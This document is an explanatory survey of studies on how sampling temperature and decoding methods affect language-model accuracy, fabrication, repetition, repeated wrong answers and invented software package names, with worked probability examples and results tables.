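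*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) presents whole-text tempering as an advantage for reasoning. A token may have a high probability only because many continuations could follow it, each of them improbable. Whole-text tempering steers away from such tokens, a few of which can decide whether a long solution succeeds. For factual answers, the benefit depends on wording. Whole-text tempering raises the probability of a false name that the model always states in the same few words, and lowers that of a true answer that it phrases in a dozen ways.

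Sampling exactly from tempered whole texts is impractical because, as *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) explains, Z is a sum over all complete texts, and their number grows exponentially with length. Recent methods approximate this sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) draws tokens from a simpler distribution and corrects each draw with a weight. The method develops several texts side by side and returns one of them, according to *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026).

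*Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses a smaller model to draft the tokens and gives each one the weight

w = p(token)^b / q(token)

where p is the large model's probability and q the small model's. A token gets a high weight if the large model rates it much more probable than the small one did. With a Llama model of 8 billion parameters and a draft model of 1 billion, this gave a pass@1 (the accuracy of a single answer) 10% higher than ordinary sampling from the large model. Pass@k for larger k was at least as good. Tempering whole texts can thus improve a single answer without reducing what repeated sampling finds, although this is one pair of models.

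### What a few more tries recover

A majority vote succeeds only if the truth leads. Pass@k asks for less: the truth has to appear at least once. If one sample is right with probability P, and the samples are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k

In the Canberra example at T = 0.25, at least one of five samples gives the right answer 91% of the time, even though a vote over many samples nearly always picks Sydney.

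In the coding, mathematics and reasoning experiments described above, Orly and colleagues identify a common group of problems that greedy decoding fails to solve and whose success rate peaks very close to T = 0. These are usually easy problems, on which the model needs only a little randomness to leave a wrong greedy path.

They do not say how large this group is, but their results at T = 0.1 give a rough idea. On programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, GPT-OSS 20B solved 34% with a single sample and 61% at least once in 16 samples. The figures were 59% and 67% for Qwen3 8B, and 18% and 27% for Mistral 7B. The increases also include problems outside this group, namely those that greedy decoding solves but a sample sometimes misses and those on which a higher temperature would work better. All these percentages exclude problems that a model almost never solved at any temperature.

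The best temperature depends on the number of tries. For Mistral 7B on the same benchmark, the share of problems solved at least once was:

| Tries | T = 0.1 | T = 0.3 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | 18.6% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 26.6% | 38.0% | 46.6% | 0.6% |
| 512 | 37.3% | 66.0% | 89.1% | 4.4% |

Of the temperatures tested, T = 0.3 was best for one try and T = 1 was best for 512 tries, although a single sample is right less often at T = 1 than at T = 0.3. At T = 0.1, most of the 512 tries repeat earlier ones. At T = 2, the samples vary, but almost none are working programs.

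To explain the shift, Orly and colleagues define a problem's hardness as

H = −1 / ln(1 − P)

This is the number of tries that gives a 63% chance of at least one success. If P is 10%, H is about 9.5. They prove that, for a given number of tries, an additional try helps most on problems whose hardness is about equal to that number, because much easier problems are already solved and much harder ones are unlikely to be solved by one more try. With 512 tries, the temperature should therefore suit problems that need hundreds of tries. Spreading the tries over several temperatures adds little once a single temperature has been tuned for that number of tries.

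These gains depend on having a way to recognize a right answer. A set of tests can do this for a program, but a person who gets 16 different names in reply to a factual question still has to find out which one is correct.

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. The study's Hi-ToM benchmark asks what characters in a story believe and lists 15 options. A blind guess is right 6.7% of the time, and 16 blind guesses include the right answer at least once 67% of the time. On the difficult Hi-ToM questions that the researchers selected, Mistral 7B at its best temperature scored 6.2% with one try and 46.5% with 16, which is worse than blind guessing. It reached 98% with 1,024 tries at T = 2, but that isn't evidence that the model could work out the answers.

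### When greedy decoding is right and the samples are wrong

Swapping the two cities in the Canberra example reverses the result. If the short opening names the true city and the longer ones usually lead to the false one, greedy decoding gives the right answer, but 54% of samples are wrong, and so is a vote over many samples at T = 1.

Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, looked for such cases among mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They tested four open models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks and drew six samples per question at T = 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9. Depending on the model and the benchmark, all six samples were wrong on 5% to 44% of the questions. Greedy decoding solved 0% to 9% of these.

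In one of these questions, a mother arranges five blue plates, two red, two green and one orange around a circular table, and the two green plates may not be adjacent. Qwen2.5 3B with greedy decoding correctly counted 756 circular arrangements, subtracted the 168 in which the green plates touch, and answered 588. All six samples gave other answers. The researchers describe this as typical of the questions their tests recovered, in which the wording allows two coherent readings and the samples all tend toward the wrong one.

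The study's headline figure is higher, at 10% to 29%, and counts questions the model solved in at least one of six runs. One run used ordinary greedy decoding. In the other five, the researchers replaced the activation of the prompt's last token at layer 26 with an artificial one, such as a list of zeros or random numbers, and then decoded greedily. The researchers stress that this is a way to examine the model, not a decoding method, and it does not show that the unaltered model would reach the same answers.

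Six wrong samples are also weak evidence that sampling cannot find an answer. If a model gives the right answer in 10% of its samples, all six will be wrong 53% of the time. A fairer test replaces one sample with one altered greedy run, so that the total number of runs stays the same. When the type of alteration was the same throughout, this reduced the number of unsolved questions by an average of only 1.7 in 1,000. It helped in eight of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Further samples would probably have recovered much of what the greedy runs did.

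Lowering the temperature made sampling miss more. For Qwen2.5 3B on school mathematics, all four samples failed on 6.7% of questions at T = 0.7 and on 8.2% at T = 0.3. Zhou and colleagues did not measure the reverse, how many of the questions that greedy decoding fails sampling can solve, so their results cannot show which method misses more.

### What the frequency of an answer tells

When answers can't be checked, the natural choice is the one that appears most often, but this vote returns the leading meaning whether it is true or false. In question B of the earlier test, the main falsehood has a probability of 98% at T = 1, so drawing more samples only makes the vote more certain to return it. In the extreme case, the same error appears in every sample.

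An answer's frequency is still informative, on average, about whether it is right. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one indisputable answer each. The researchers put each question to several OpenAI models 100 times at T = 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with how often that answer was right.

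For every model, more frequent answers were more often right. Accuracy matched frequency most closely for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, where the two were roughly equal. When asked instead to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it.

Two features of the test affect how reliable it is. First, the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, so these models err more often on this set than they would on an ordinary sample of questions. Second, the researchers grouped answers by matching the text, not the meaning, which lowers the measured frequency of an answer that the model words in several ways. For example, a strict match would count "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" as different answers, and about a third of the right answers are dates.

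The newer experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, described above, avoid the second problem because they group answers by meaning. The match was again close across four sets of open-ended questions, at least for base models that answered directly.

A vote can return wrong answers even when frequency matches accuracy. If answers that make up 80% of the samples are right 80% of the time, the vote is wrong on one in five of those questions. A vote can also be accurate when the match is poor because, as Nakkiran and colleagues note, accuracy depends only on which meaning is most frequent. Suppose the true answer makes up 40% of the samples on every question and the rest are spread over many different errors. A large vote is then always right, even though the winning answer's frequency is only 40%.

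In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, at least one of the 1,000 samples was right on 44.3% of the questions, but the most frequent answer was right on only 22.0%. Choosing the most frequent answer therefore missed the correct one on about half of the questions where it appeared. Gekhman and colleagues note that some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since a model that names enough record labels will sometimes name the right one.

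### True answers that never appear

On the other 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. The study's main purpose was to find out whether the models nevertheless held information about the right answer.

The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question, they collected each model's greedy answer and its 1,000 samples, and a language model graded each one against the known answer. If the known answer was not among the model's answers, they added it by hand.

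They then scored every answer on the list in several ways. These included the probability that the model would produce the answer and P(True), the probability the model assigns to the answer being true when asked to check it. Another score came from a probe on the model's activations for the question and answer together. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer, using greedy answers as the correct examples and answers sampled at a high temperature as the wrong ones.

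To measure knowledge of a fact, they took every pair of one right and one wrong answer to a question and counted how often the right one scored higher:

K = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs

K resembles AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question. A value of 1 means every right answer scores above every wrong one.

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with an engine made by BMW. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" 1.2% and the full correct name, "Volvo Buses", almost zero. "Volvo" also counts as correct and appeared among the samples, but "Volvo Buses" never did. The list has two right and four wrong answers, which makes eight pairs of a right answer with a wrong one. The model's probabilities ordered three of these pairs correctly, so K is 0.375. P(True) ordered five correctly. The probe ordered all eight correctly,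 with "Volvo Buses" first at 0.465 and "BMW" near the bottom at 0.024. Since even its highest score was below one half, the probe did not rate any answer on the list as probably right.

Across all three models and all four types of question, the probe had a higher average K than any score based on the model's output. The average relative difference was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best of the output-based scores, which suggests that a model can sometimes identify a correct answer that it rarely produces.

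For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though no right answer appeared in 1,000 samples. The share was 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a 0.3% chance per sample would fail to appear in 1,000 samples only about 5% of the time, so most of these answers probably have an even lower chance.

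Some of the 9% could be luck. That 9% is about one in six of the questions on which every sample was wrong. An uninformative score would rank the truth first one time in six if the list held five wrong answers, and one time in 101 if it held a hundred. The finding is therefore strongest for questions that drew many different wrong answers. A preference for answers to which the model assigns high probability would not explain the finding, because the added answers were very improbable.

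The probe helped only a little in choosing among the answers that did appear. Picking the answer it scored highest among the 1,000 samples gave an accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. Adding the missing true answers to the lists raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, a gain that no vote or other way of choosing among the original samples could have produced.

All the samples came from T = 1, so the study leaves open whether a higher temperature would have produced the missing answers.

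## Measured error rates at different temperatures

In published measurements, the effect of temperature on accuracy varies with the model and the task. When chat models give one-line answers about a supplied document, accuracy falls by about one percentage point as T rises from 0 to 1. On school mathematics, models without chat training can lose more than half of their right answers. Two common beliefs, that T = 0 is safest for factual work and that the setting hardly matters at or below 1, each hold in some conditions and fail in others.

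### Questions about supplied documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, March 2026) reports the largest of these tests. In it, 35 open models answered questions about documents at T = 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each setting. The runs used 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them input. A program built the documents from a database of invented facts, so every question had a known answer and grading needed no human or AI judge. Each prompt held about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens.

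Some questions ask for a fact in a single document. Others require combining several documents, for instance to count or add up entries. The rest ask about people or things that appear nowhere in the text, or about details that a document leaves out. The correct response to this last group is that the information is missing, and a made-up answer counts as a fabrication.

The table shows which temperature gave the best result in 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware.

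| Measure | T = 0 best | T = 0.4, 0.7 or 1 best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Finding a fact in one document | 42 | 48 |
| Combining several documents | 51 | 39 |
| Fewest fabrications | 42 | 48 |

T = 0 came first in 42 of the 90 cases, compared with the 22 or 23 expected if temperature made no difference. Roig concludes that setting T to 0 can increase fabrication for the majority of models, because a higher temperature did better in the other 48 cases. But those cases are divided among three settings, and one setting would have had to win at least 43 of them to beat T = 0. The counts therefore don't show that T = 0 is a poor choice for avoiding fabrication. They suggest that a developer who tests several temperatures on one model will often find one that scores better than 0, although the best of three noisy results will sometimes win by luck.

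The differences are also small. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points, and at 200,000 tokens most gaps were below that. A few models were more sensitive, with gaps of 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.9 points for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

The study's tables allow a similar estimate for fabrication. At 32,000 tokens, choosing the temperature and hardware that give the fewest fabrications, instead of those that give the highest accuracy, lowers the fabrication rate by a median of only 0.2 percentage points across the 35 models. The largest reduction is 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B, which still fabricates answers to 49.5% of the questions about missing information. The choice of model matters far more. Each model's lowest rate ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny, with a median of about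 25%. Text length can matter as much. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 70% at 200,000.

Some of the apparent temperature effects may be noise. Even at T = 0, Qwen3 235B had a fabrication rate of 24.0% on one server and 21.6% on another with the same type of processor. That difference is as large as many of the differences between temperatures.

Roig also reports that DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens was exactly 14.38% at T = 0, 0.4 and 0.7 on AMD hardware, which is hard to explain if the temperature setting was working normally. On Nvidia hardware, the rate rose with temperature, from 6.35% to 8.43%. Roig suspects that the servers ran different versions of vLLM, the program that generated the answers. At T = 0, the rates on the two types of hardware differed by 8 points, about four times the increase with temperature on Nvidia hardware.

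Roig, who designed the test method, works for Kamiwaza AI, and Signal65 provided the computing power. Neither company has an obvious interest in which temperature performs best. The results cover only open models, so they may not apply to commercial ones.

### Endless repetition at T = 0

The study gives clearer evidence against T = 0 for another kind of failure. With long documents, some models got stuck in a loop and generated text until they reached the length limit. The table gives the percentage of responses that hit the limit.

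| Model and text length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29 | 12.41 | 11.10 | 8.44 |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

For eight of the ten models with notable rates of cut-off responses, the rate fell at every step from T = 0 to T = 1. GLM 4.7 had the largest relative drop, with 48 times as many cut-off responses at T = 0 as at T = 1, though both numbers were small. At 32,000 tokens, most models had almost no cut-off responses at any temperature.

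The likely cause is the self-reinforcing repetition that Holtzman and colleagues described, which a random draw can break. The measure is indirect, because a response that is merely very long also hits the limit. A response that never ends is also a different failure from a false statement, since the user can see at once that something is wrong but often can't spot a made-up name.

### Small changes up to T = 1

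An earlier study supports the belief that temperature hardly matters. In 2024, Renze and Guven gave nine models a 100-question multiple-choice exam, with ten attempts at each question, and found no statistically significant change in accuracy between T = 0 and T = 1. They found the same when they tested GPT-3.5 on 1,000 questions. Above T = 1, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the smaller exam dropped quickly and reached zero at about T = 1.6, where its text had become incoherent.

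The statistical test found no significant change, but it could have missed a small one. With 100 questions, a difference of a few points is hard to tell from chance. The test also treated the results at each temperature as if they came from different questions, which makes small, consistent changes harder to detect. Most of the models did get slightly worse as the temperature rose.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline using more questions in *MemoReason*, a newer study of whether models reason better about familiar people and places than about invented ones. They wrote 1,200 questions about the introductions of Wikipedia articles and made ten further versions of each document with fictitious names, numbers and dates. To check whether greedy decoding had caused their results, they repeated the test with two models at T = 0.5 and T = 1, three times at each setting.

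| Model | Documents | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Real | 69.7% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Fictitious | 66.5% | 66.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Real | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Fictitious | 88.8% | 88.7% | 88.1% |

Accuracy falls at every step in all four rows, but the total loss is never more than 1.2 points. On the real documents, the loss is about ten questions out of 1,200 for OLMo and eight for Qwen. These losses are smaller than the margins of error on the individual scores. The test also helps keep accuracy stable, because the answer is a single short line and the model can usually find the facts in the document.

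In July 2026, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tested a much wider range of temperatures, from 0.2 to 2, in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. Their model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3 8B further trained to predict events. A typical question asks where a court hearing will take place, and the prompt usually includes news articles. The researchers drew ten answers to each of 296 questions at ten temperatures.

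Accuracy stayed within a point of 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6, then fell to 33% at T = 2. Much of this fall may come from formatting, because at T = 2 the grading program could extract an answer from only 92% of the responses. If the other 8% would have been right as often as the rest, the formatting failures alone would lower accuracy from 37% to 34%.

The answers changed much more than the accuracy did. The most common answer to a question made up 66% of the samples on average at T = 0.2 and 30% at T = 2. The 30% figure is probably somewhat too low. On average, 33% of the samples were right, so if all the right answers to a question had been grouped together, the largest group would have averaged at least 33%. The researchers must therefore have separated some answers to the same question that they graded as right.

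The model's stated confidence stayed near 50% throughout the sweep, even as its samples disagreed more. The sweep shows that accuracy can be stable from T = 0.2 upward, but it has no greedy run, so it doesn't show whether T = 0 would have been more accurate.

### Large losses without chat training

Sampling a single answer lowers other models' scores much more. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (*CoCoA*, 2025) compared greedy answers with one sample at T = 1 to decide which kind to use in their tests of detection signals. They used three base models, which have no chat training. For the samples, they kept the 50 most probable tokens at each step and applied no top-p filter. Each cell gives the greedy score, then the sampled score.

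| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, trivia | 0.686 / 0.625 | 0.743 / 0.655 | 0.557 / 0.473 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.590 / 0.430 | 0.633 / 0.558 | 0.713 / 0.639 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.548 / 0.234 | 0.382 / 0.169 | 0.776 / 0.313 |

The MMLU and GSM8K scores are the fraction of answers that were correct. The TriviaQA score is an automatic rating of how well the answer matches the reference, so a drop of 0.06 doesn't mean that 6% more answers were wrong.

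The loss on MMLU may seem surprising, because the answer is a single letter. It is about what one would expect from a calibrated model, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are usually calibrated when they answer directly. Suppose that on every question a calibrated model gives its top letter a probability of 59% and divides the rest equally among the other three. Greedy decoding is then right 59% of the time. The expected accuracy of a sample is

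0.59² + 3 × (0.41 / 3)² = 0.40

or 40%, close to the 43% that Vashurin and colleagues measured for Llama.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat training often makes models overconfident. If a model gives its top letter a probability of 95% on every question, 95% of its samples at T = 1 match the greedy answer. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 can then change the model's score by at most 5 points, whether the top letter is right or wrong. Overconfidence can therefore make temperature seem harmless, which would help explain why the chat models' scores changed so little in the newer tests, although those tests also used different questions.

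A top-p filter can have the same effect, because it sometimes leaves only the most probable token. So two studies that both report results "at T = 1" may have allowed very different amounts of randomness.

The larger losses on mathematics come instead from the length of the solutions. Llama's sampled solutions were right only 43% as often as its greedy ones. If a solution had 100 tokens and a single bad draw would spoil it, a 0.85% risk of a bad draw at each token would produce this result.

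The forecasting model also reasons before it answers, yet its accuracy was stable up to T = 1.6, so length alone does not explain the effect of temperature. A further experiment by Sarfati and colleagues suggests why. When they made a larger model from the same family answer without reasoning, it gave the same answer on 67% of the questions as it most often gave after reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points. If the reasoning seldom determines the answer, a badly sampled token within it does little harm. In a mathematical solution, later steps use the results of earlier ones, so a wrong number carries through to the end.

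On some tasks, drawing several samples and keeping the most probable one recovers the accuracy lost through sampling. On MMLU, this raised Llama's accuracy to 59.7%, slightly above the greedy score. On mathematics, Llama's accuracy reached only 26.1%, or 43.2% when Vashurin and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for length. Falcon's most probable solution was correct 20.5% of the time, compared with 31.3% for a randomly chosen one. The unadjusted probability favors short texts, and a short solution may have left out steps the model needed.

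### Where in a text randomness does harm

Open-ended text contains many facts, and the effect of a random draw depends on where in the text it falls. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had models of five sizes continue short prompts about topics with a Wikipedia article, then counted the names, dates and similar details that did not appear in the article. A detail can be true without being in the article, but in a sample of 200 texts this measure agreed fairly well with an expert's judgment.

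For the largest model (530 billion parameters), 20.9% of these details were missing from the article with greedy decoding and 33.3% with top-p at 0.9. Greedy decoding produced fewer such errors at every model size. But it also caused much more repetition, in 15.9% of the largest model's texts and 59% of the smallest model's, while sampling almost never caused any.

Some of the errors that remained under greedy decoding are falsehoods that the model ranks first. For example, the 530-billion-parameter model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman. The author is Nicholas Sparks, whose books are similar to Forman's.

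Lee and colleagues suggested that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than at its start. At the beginning, many continuations are compatible with the truth. After "Samuel Witwer's father is", only a few are. They therefore designed factual-nucleus sampling, which lowers p over the course of each sentence. For the token at position t,

p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

where λ sets how quickly p falls and ω is a lower limit. At the start of each new sentence, p returns to its original value. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the filter starts at 0.9, is down to about 0.59 at the fifth token and stays at 0.3 from the twelfth. The results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters were:

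| Method | Details not in the article | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 33.1% |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus sampling | 42.1% | 7.1% |

Factual-nucleus sampling comes close to the error rate of greedy decoding with far less repetition. This only indirectly supports the idea that randomness causes more errors late in a sentence, because the method also reduces total randomness. A comparison with lower, fixed values of p is more informative, and in that comparison factual-nucleus sampling made fewer errors at the same level of repetition or variety. A direct test would also try the opposite schedule, with little randomness at the start of a sentence and more at the end.

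Position in the sentence is a crude guide to risk, since a name or a date can also come first. In *Control the Temperature* (2025), Troshin and colleagues replaced the fixed schedule with a small trained classifier that estimates how likely a random draw at each position is to lead to an error. Their method, selective sampling, takes the most probable token where the risk is high and samples at a high temperature elsewhere. They developed it for mathematics problems, after finding that wrong draws at sensitive positions reduced the accuracy of sampling.

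In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) prompted models to continue lists that have fewer true entries than the prompt asks for, such as 25 colors of the Olympic rings, which have only five. Under greedy decoding, small models mostly repeated earlier entries, while larger models more often made up new entries. Random sampling reduced repetition but increased the number of false entries.

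This seems to conflict with Roig's results, in which a higher temperature reduced loops without a general rise in fabrication. The two tests differ in what a model can correctly write instead of repeating itself. Once a list contains all five colors, any new color is false, so a draw that breaks the repetition is likely to add an error. In the document test, a response that avoids a loop can still end with the right answer or a statement that the information is missing.

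### When a refusal counts as right

If a test accepts "the document does not say" as a right answer, a higher temperature can either increase or reduce fabrication. Consider two invented questions about a person whom a document never mentions. On the first, the model gives the refusal a probability of 30% at T = 1 and spreads the rest equally over ten made-up answers. On the second, the refusal has 40%, and a single made-up answer, perhaps copied from a similar person in the text, has 60%. The chance of a fabrication is:

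| Question | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten made-up answers | 0% | 21% | 70% |
| One made-up answer | 100% | 73% | 60% |

Greedy decoding is safest on the first question because the refusal is more probable than any single made-up answer. On the second question, greedy decoding produces a made-up answer every time, and sampling helps. A mixture of both types of question could produce a nearly even split like the one in Roig's counts.

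Refusals also affect how to interpret accuracy that stays flat across temperatures. A refusal is the right answer to a third of the questions in the test by Tighidet and colleagues, but it earns no credit on an ordinary trivia test. Accuracy on the trivia test therefore stays the same if a higher temperature replaces some false names with "I don't know", which reduces the number of false statements the user reads, or replaces refusals with false names, which increases it. Measuring the effect of temperature on false statements requires counting wrong answers and refusals separately.

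### What a flat average can hide

Even without refusals, the same accuracy at two temperatures can come from different errors. Suppose greedy decoding answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. At T = 1, samples are right 90% of the time on those 60 questions and 15% on the other 40. The expected number of right answers is 54 + 6, which is again 60. Of the 40 expected wrong answers, 34 are on questions that greedy decoding also gets wrong, and six are on questions that it gets right.

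Renze and Guven saw signs of this on two of their ten exams, one on analytical reasoning for law school admission and one on SAT mathematics. At T = 0, GPT-3.5 tended to get a problem right in all ten attempts or in none. At higher temperatures, its results on individual problems were more mixed, and the differences were statistically significant.

The forecasting results are harder to interpret. The fall in agreement from 66% to 30% could mean that the model gained right answers on some questions and lost them on others, or that it replaced one wrong answer with several different ones, which wouldn't change accuracy. About 63% of its answers were wrong, so there was room for the second kind of change. Some gains and losses probably did offset each other, because the curves that Orly and colleagues measured for individual problems rise in some cases and fall in others. Measuring how much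 this offsetting contributes to a flat average requires comparing the answers to each question at both temperatures.

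## Wrong answers that repeat in every sample

On some questions, a model gives the same wrong answer every time it samples, so asking again does not expose the mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors, define them precisely, and count them in nine chat models.

Tan and colleagues start from the greedy answer. If a grading model marks it wrong, they draw 15 samples at T = 0.5, with no top-p or top-k filter. Another program compares the greedy answer and the samples in pairs, and treats two texts as equivalent if each implies the other. The greedy answer counts as a repeated error if all 16 texts are equivalent, and as a varying error otherwise. Refusals count as neither. In a manual review of 300 grades, Tan and colleagues disagreed with the grading model once.

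### What 15 matching samples establish

Whether an error counts as repeated depends partly on the temperature and the number of samples. For example, at T = 1, the main falsehood has a probability of 60% in question A from the earlier test and 98% in question B. The table gives the chance that every sample repeats it.

| Samples | T | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 32% | 99.9% |
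| 15 | 0.5 | 3.4% | 99.8% |
| 15 | 1 | 0.05% | 74% |
| 100 | 1 | almost 0% | 13% |

With 15 samples at T = 0.5, the label separates the two questions well. With only five samples, about a third of errors like A would receive it. With 100 samples at T = 1, most errors like B would lose it, although the model's underlying probabilities are the same.

A model that gives the same wrong answer in 15 samples may still give the right answer in others. If the right answer has a probability of 18% in each sample, all 15 will be wrong about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, 15 wrong answers therefore rule out only probabilities above about 18%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 samples, all of them wrong.

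The limit is higher still for a user who samples at T = 1. If a model has only two possible answers and gives them in a single step, a true answer with a probability of 18% at T = 0.5 has a probability of 32% at T = 1. For most repeated errors, the true answer is probably much less likely than this, but the label doesn't guarantee it.

Comparing meanings can also make the count too low. "Sydney, the largest city" implies "Sydney", but "Sydney" does not imply the longer answer. A strict comparison may therefore treat the two as different and classify the error as varying, even though both name the same wrong city.

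### How repeated errors change with model size

Tan and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion. They used questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a school science dataset. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

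Repeated errors make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger. Suppose a small model makes 300 varying errors and 100 repeated ones, and a large model makes 100 of each. The large model makes half as many errors, but 50% of them repeat, compared with 25% for the small model.

The count of repeated errors stays level across model sizes, but the errors themselves may differ. A larger model may correct some of them and, because it is more certain, give the same wrong answer every time to questions on which a smaller model's answers varied. Separating the two effects would require tracking individual questions across model sizes. The trend comes from open models of 2024 and may not hold for much larger or newer ones.

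In another experiment, a moderate temperature rarely changed whether a short answer was right. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, asked three base models more than 20,000 questions from each of two sets. They took one greedy answer and five samples at T = 0.5 for each question. The table gives the percentage of questions with each result.

| Model and questions | All six right | Mixed | All six wrong |
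|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 66.0 | 3.4 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 67.1 | 3.8 | 29.1 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 64.6 | 3.6 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 30.8 | 4.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Natural Questions | 34.5 | 5.3 | 60.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 31.1 | 4.7 | 64.2 |

At most about one question in 20 gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. The last column can include questions whose six wrong answers were all different, so it is not a count of repeated errors. It also includes some right answers that were worded differently from the reference answer, because the grading required an exact match.

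Simhi and colleagues take six wrong answers as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge, which is a strong conclusion from so few samples. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per question at T = 1 and found at least one right answer for about twice as many questions as greedy decoding got right.

### Invented software packages

The clearest published evidence of repeated wrong answers comes from code. Programmers download packages, which are ready-made bundles of code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. These errors are easy to study because a program can check each name against a registry, so no person or other model has to judge what the answer means.

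Repeated wrong answers are also a security risk. An attacker who knows which nonexistent package names a model suggests can register one and upload malicious code under it. The next programmer who follows the model's suggestion then installs that code. A name that appears in every sample is more useful to an attacker than one that appears once.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of these mentions were of packages that don't exist. To find out whether the invented names were accidents, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one, ran each prompt ten more times, and counted how often the same name came back.

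| Times the name returned in ten runs | Share of names |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
| 1 | about 3% |
| 2 to 9 | about 15% |
| 10 | 43% |

The two middle rows follow from the researchers' statement that 58% of the names returned more than once. If every name had the same chance of returning, the table could not have peaks at both ends. If that chance were 60%, only 0.6% of names would return all ten times and 0.01% would never return. The set must therefore include both invented names that the model is very likely to produce and invented names that came from an unusual draw.

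As with the 15 samples above, a wrong answer that returns in all ten runs is not certain to return every time, since that result is compatible with a 74% chance in each run. The researchers do not state the temperature of the repeats. In the main tests, the open models wrote code at T = 0.7 but listed the packages they would need at T = 0.01, which is very close to greedy decoding. If the repeats used the same settings, the low temperature could account for part of the 43%.

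The results of varying the temperature fit a mixture of the two kinds of error. For OpenAI's models, the share of invented package names rose only slightly between T = 0 and T = 1, then sharply. At T = 2 it reached 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5, compared with about 4% and 6% in the main Python tests. At their highest temperature settings, the open models named more invented packages than real ones. Lowering the temperature removes many of the accidents, but an invented name that ranks first still appears at T = 0.

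Spracklen and colleagues also tried filtering tokens with several values of top-p, top-k and min-p, but the rate of invention rose by an average of 1.16%. These filters always keep the most probable token, so they can't remove an invention made of the most probable token at each step.

### Little effect of temperature in Rust

In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), Zheng, Guan and Liu studied another programming language, Rust, whose packages are called crates, and found no clear effect of temperature. Six models wrote code for 2,794 tasks, and 22% of the crate names in that code matched no known crate.

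The researchers then compared four models at five temperatures from 0 to 2. The rates stayed between about 16% and 26% without a consistent trend, and the effect of temperature was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). Model size made no clear difference. Qwen2.5-Coder had a rate of 20.4% with 0.5 billion parameters and 20.1% with 32 billion.

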